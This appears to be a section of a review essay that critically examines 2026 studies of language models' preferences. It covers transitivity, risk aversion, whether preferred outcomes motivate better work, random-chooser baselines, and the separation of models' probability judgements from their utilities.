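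Noise could also account for much of the shortfall. Suppose a model prefers a fixed statement to the bottom three steps of a ladder and prefers the top four steps to the statement. Its win rates should be 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1. Suppose also that it has an independent 10 percent chance at each step of giving the wrong answer in all 20 trials. This is an extreme form of noise, but the experiment used a temperature of 0, so repeated trials should mostly give the same answer. The chance of no errors is 0.9⁷, or about 48 percent. The model would still pass with some errors, such as one at step 4, which only moves the point where the ladder overtakes the statement. Counting these cases, it would pass about 60 percent of the time, almost exactly the average in the study. With a 5 percent error rate, it would pass about 78 percent of the time.

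Ajayi and colleagues reply that noise should affect all topics equally, but average scores without reasoning ranged from 38 percent on personal freedom to 68 percent on life and species. That is some evidence against uniform noise, but those two topics had only three and four ladders. Noise also has a larger effect when the options are close in value, which may be more common in some topics than in others.

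The test can also be too lenient. A model that always answered "A" would have a win rate of 0.5 at every step, so all its curves would pass. Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest score, but only 58 percent of its curves showed a statistically reliable trend, the smallest share of any model. In all three GPT-5.4 models, reasoning raised the score but made reliable trends less common. Some of the improvement may therefore come from flatter curves. A flat curve can be sensible, for instance when the fixed statement is better than every step of the ladder, but it is little evidence that the model values the property.

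### Choosing investments

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, chose outcomes that are easier to compare. They asked twelve models, including versions of GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini, Llama and Qwen, to choose between investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return and standard deviation, a measure of its risk, and the model answered with a single letter. The researchers scored the answers on six indices:

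| Index | What a score of 1 means | Lowest and highest scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model always names one of the listed options | 0.758 to 1 |
| Reflexivity | It is equally likely to choose either of two identical portfolios | 0 to 0.836 |
| Monotonicity | It favours a portfolio with a higher return and lower risk | 1 in every model |
| Transitivity | Its choice between A and C fits its choices between A and B and between B and C | 0.857 to 1 |
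| Continuity | As one portfolio gradually improves, the model passes through indifference | 1 in every model |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a clearly worse third portfolio leaves the odds between the first two unchanged | 0.122 to 0.920 |

Several of these names are misleading if we read them as von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. The completeness index measures whether the model follows the instruction to answer "A" or "B", which even an agent with gaps in its preferences can do. The continuity index varies returns and risks instead of mixing lotteries. Monotonicity is an added constraint, and Buchanan and Foster note that a risk-seeking agent could rationally violate it.

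Models did worst on reflexivity. Several scored almost 0 because they nearly always picked the same letter when choosing between identical portfolios. An expected utility maximiser may do that too, since any choice between them is optimal. The habit matters only if it also affects choices between different portfolios.

Independence of irrelevant alternatives also differs from the independence axiom. It requires the odds of choosing one option over another to stay the same when a third is added. A score of 0.122 on a single comparison would mean that the third portfolio changed the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. If the odds fell from 30:1 to 2:1, the model would still usually make the same choice. But if they started at 2:1, a change of that size could reverse the model's preference.

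Transitivity is therefore the only index that directly tests one of the four axioms. Four models scored 1, and Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest score, 0.857. A model that chose at random would score about 0.5. The scores combine both orders of presentation, so they may not show cycles that occur in only one order.

To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers fitted the function V = μ − β(σ² + μ²), where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation and β is the degree of risk aversion. Every model was risk-averse, with β between about 0.003 and 0.011. Suppose portfolio A has an expected return of 5 percent and a standard deviation of 10, and portfolio B has 8 percent and 25. With β = 0.003, A scores about 4.6 and B about 5.9. With β = 0.011, A scores about 3.6 and B about 0.4. Two models could therefore give opposite advice on the same question without either violating any axiom.

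Buchanan and Foster also changed this attitude by training two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one to have a β of 0.0001 and the other 0.0045. On new choices, they measured β values of 0.000087 and 0.00456, respectively. So in a narrow domain, engineers can specify a utility function and train a model to follow it closely.

In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), versions of prospect theory usually fitted language models' choices between money gambles best, so a quadratic function isn't necessarily the best description of how they gamble. Prospect theory fitted best partly because the models preferred a sure sum to a gamble with the same expected value. Most choices still followed expected value. Llama 4 Maverick was an exception, and every theory of choice based on money fitted its choices poorly.

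### Offering models what they prefer

A model might rank outcomes consistently when asked but not use that ranking otherwise. *Utility Engineering* made an initial check for this by asking models open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility a little over 60 percent of the time, though these answers are still stated preferences.

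Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted Thurstonian utilities for seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 Mini and Kimi K2.5. The outcomes were government policies and numbers of lives saved among people of different religions, people of different countries, and animal species. The utilities predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944. Some of this accuracy may come from a simple preference for saving more lives, since the score was lowest for the policies, though still high at 0.921.

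The models then wrote essays, grant proposal abstracts and technical incident reports, and translated Chinese into English. The prompt presented each task as a competition and said that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if the model's entry won. This outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version of the prompt and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which piece of writing was better, without seeing the offer.

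| Comparison | How often the first version won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against less preferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against ordinary prompt | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no reliable difference in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Asking for effort improved the writing in 25 of them, so the models could do better and the judges could tell when they did. Larger differences in utility didn't help, and neither did letting models reason before writing essays. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 people didn't produce better work than a competition with no stated outcome.

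Expected utility theory doesn't say that an agent must work harder for every outcome it likes. For an agent that cares only about the prize and the effort, the value of trying harder is

(increase in the chance of winning) × (utility of the prize) − (cost of effort)

If a model assigns zero probability to the sponsor keeping its promise, the first term is zero and the prize shouldn't affect the model's work. The null result is then compatible with real preferences about the outcomes. The effect of harmful outcomes suggests that the models didn't ignore the promises altogether, but training to avoid harmful requests could produce that effect even if the models never estimated what the sponsor would do.

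A different explanation is that models have the preferences but always do their best because effort is no burden to them. Their improvement when asked for effort rules this out. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes aren't evidence that those outcomes motivate a model elsewhere. That warning is right whatever explains the null result. They also report that earlier in 2026 Slama and colleagues found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and some of their refusals, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

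### What a random chooser would score

The studies reach such different scores partly because some of their tests are much easier to pass by chance, a familiar problem with consistency tests. The table converts each result to a success rate:

| Study | Requirement | Source of the requirement | Random chooser | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | No cycle among three outcomes | Transitivity | 75% | Over 99% for the largest |
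| Buchanan and Foster | The choice between A and C fits the other two | Transitivity | 50% | 86–100% |
| Wasson and colleagues | One ranking fits 21 choices | Transitivity | 0.24% | 60% |
| Buchanan and Foster | Higher return with lower risk is better | Added constraint | 50% | 100% |
| Ajayi and colleagues | The win rate never falls along a ladder | Added constraint | About 0.2% | 10–80% |
| Zhou and Ackerman | Better work for a preferred outcome | Stated preferences guide action | 50% | 51% |

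A success rate of 60 percent on 21 choices is therefore better evidence of structure than 60 percent on three. The results on transitivity are compatible, because a model that rarely forms a cycle in any one triple can still form one somewhere among 35. The incentive experiment could have failed even if every model had passed all the other tests, because no axiom connects an agent's stated preferences with how well it writes.

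All these findings are about the models tested, the newest of which date from the first half of 2026. Companies have since released considerably more capable models. Several experiments also required an immediate one-word answer, while many current systems reason at length before they act.

### Separating credences from utilities

Most of these experiments specify the outcomes or their probabilities. In practice a model usually has to judge the probabilities itself, so a strange choice may come from its credences or from its utilities. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate the two. They gave medical cases to GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4 Scout. They asked for the probability that a patient had a condition and, separately, for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out or defer. From the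 answers, they inferred the disutility the model assigned to a false alarm, a missed case and a deferral.

Suppose a false diagnosis has a loss of 1, a missed illness a loss of 4, and deferring a loss of 0.5. If the probability of illness is 0.2, diagnosing it has an expected loss of 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 and ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, so the model should defer. If the probability is 0.05, ruling it out has an expected loss of 0.05 × 4 = 0.2 and is the best choice.

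The inferred costs, combined with the stated probabilities, matched between 61 and 82 percent of decisions, depending on the model. The costs the models gave when asked matched only 24 to 60 percent, so a model's description of its own goals was a poor guide to its decisions. The closer match for the inferred costs is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers fitted those costs to the same decisions, and some models deferred almost every time, which is easy to fit with a very low cost of deferral.

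When Yamin and colleagues also added each model's own stated probability to the prompt, the match rose to between 85 and 100 percent, so the models followed a consistent rule more closely. When they instead supplied the correct probability, the inferred costs changed as well, and models behaved as if deferring had a higher cost. In expected utility theory, learning a probability should change an agent's credence but not its utilities. Predictions based on that assumption failed, and the larger the predicted improvement, the smaller the actual one tended to be. Predictions that allowed the costs to change did much better.

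Telling models which costs to use usually moved their decisions in the right direction, but some moved too far, some not far enough, and a minority moved the wrong way. A hospital that specified its priorities in a prompt would therefore still need to check the model's decisions.

The probabilities that models state can also be incoherent. *Latent Coherence* (2026) tested whether seven frontier models follow the law of total probability. If a model assigns a probability of 0.2 to a storm, and a probability of 0.9 to a flight delay in a storm and 0.1 otherwise, it should assign the delay an overall probability of 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. Coherence varied about 4.5-fold across the models. Persistent incoherence on a question was a sign that the answer was wrong, but was unrelated to how long the model reasoned.

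Similar problems arise when a model estimates someone else's utilities. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked six models for numerical judgements about people's preferences over flights, apartments and hotels, such as how much a person would pay. They found large and persistent inconsistencies that no single utility function could reproduce. A booking assistant that estimates its user's utilities this way could recommend different flights depending on which questions its designer asked the model.
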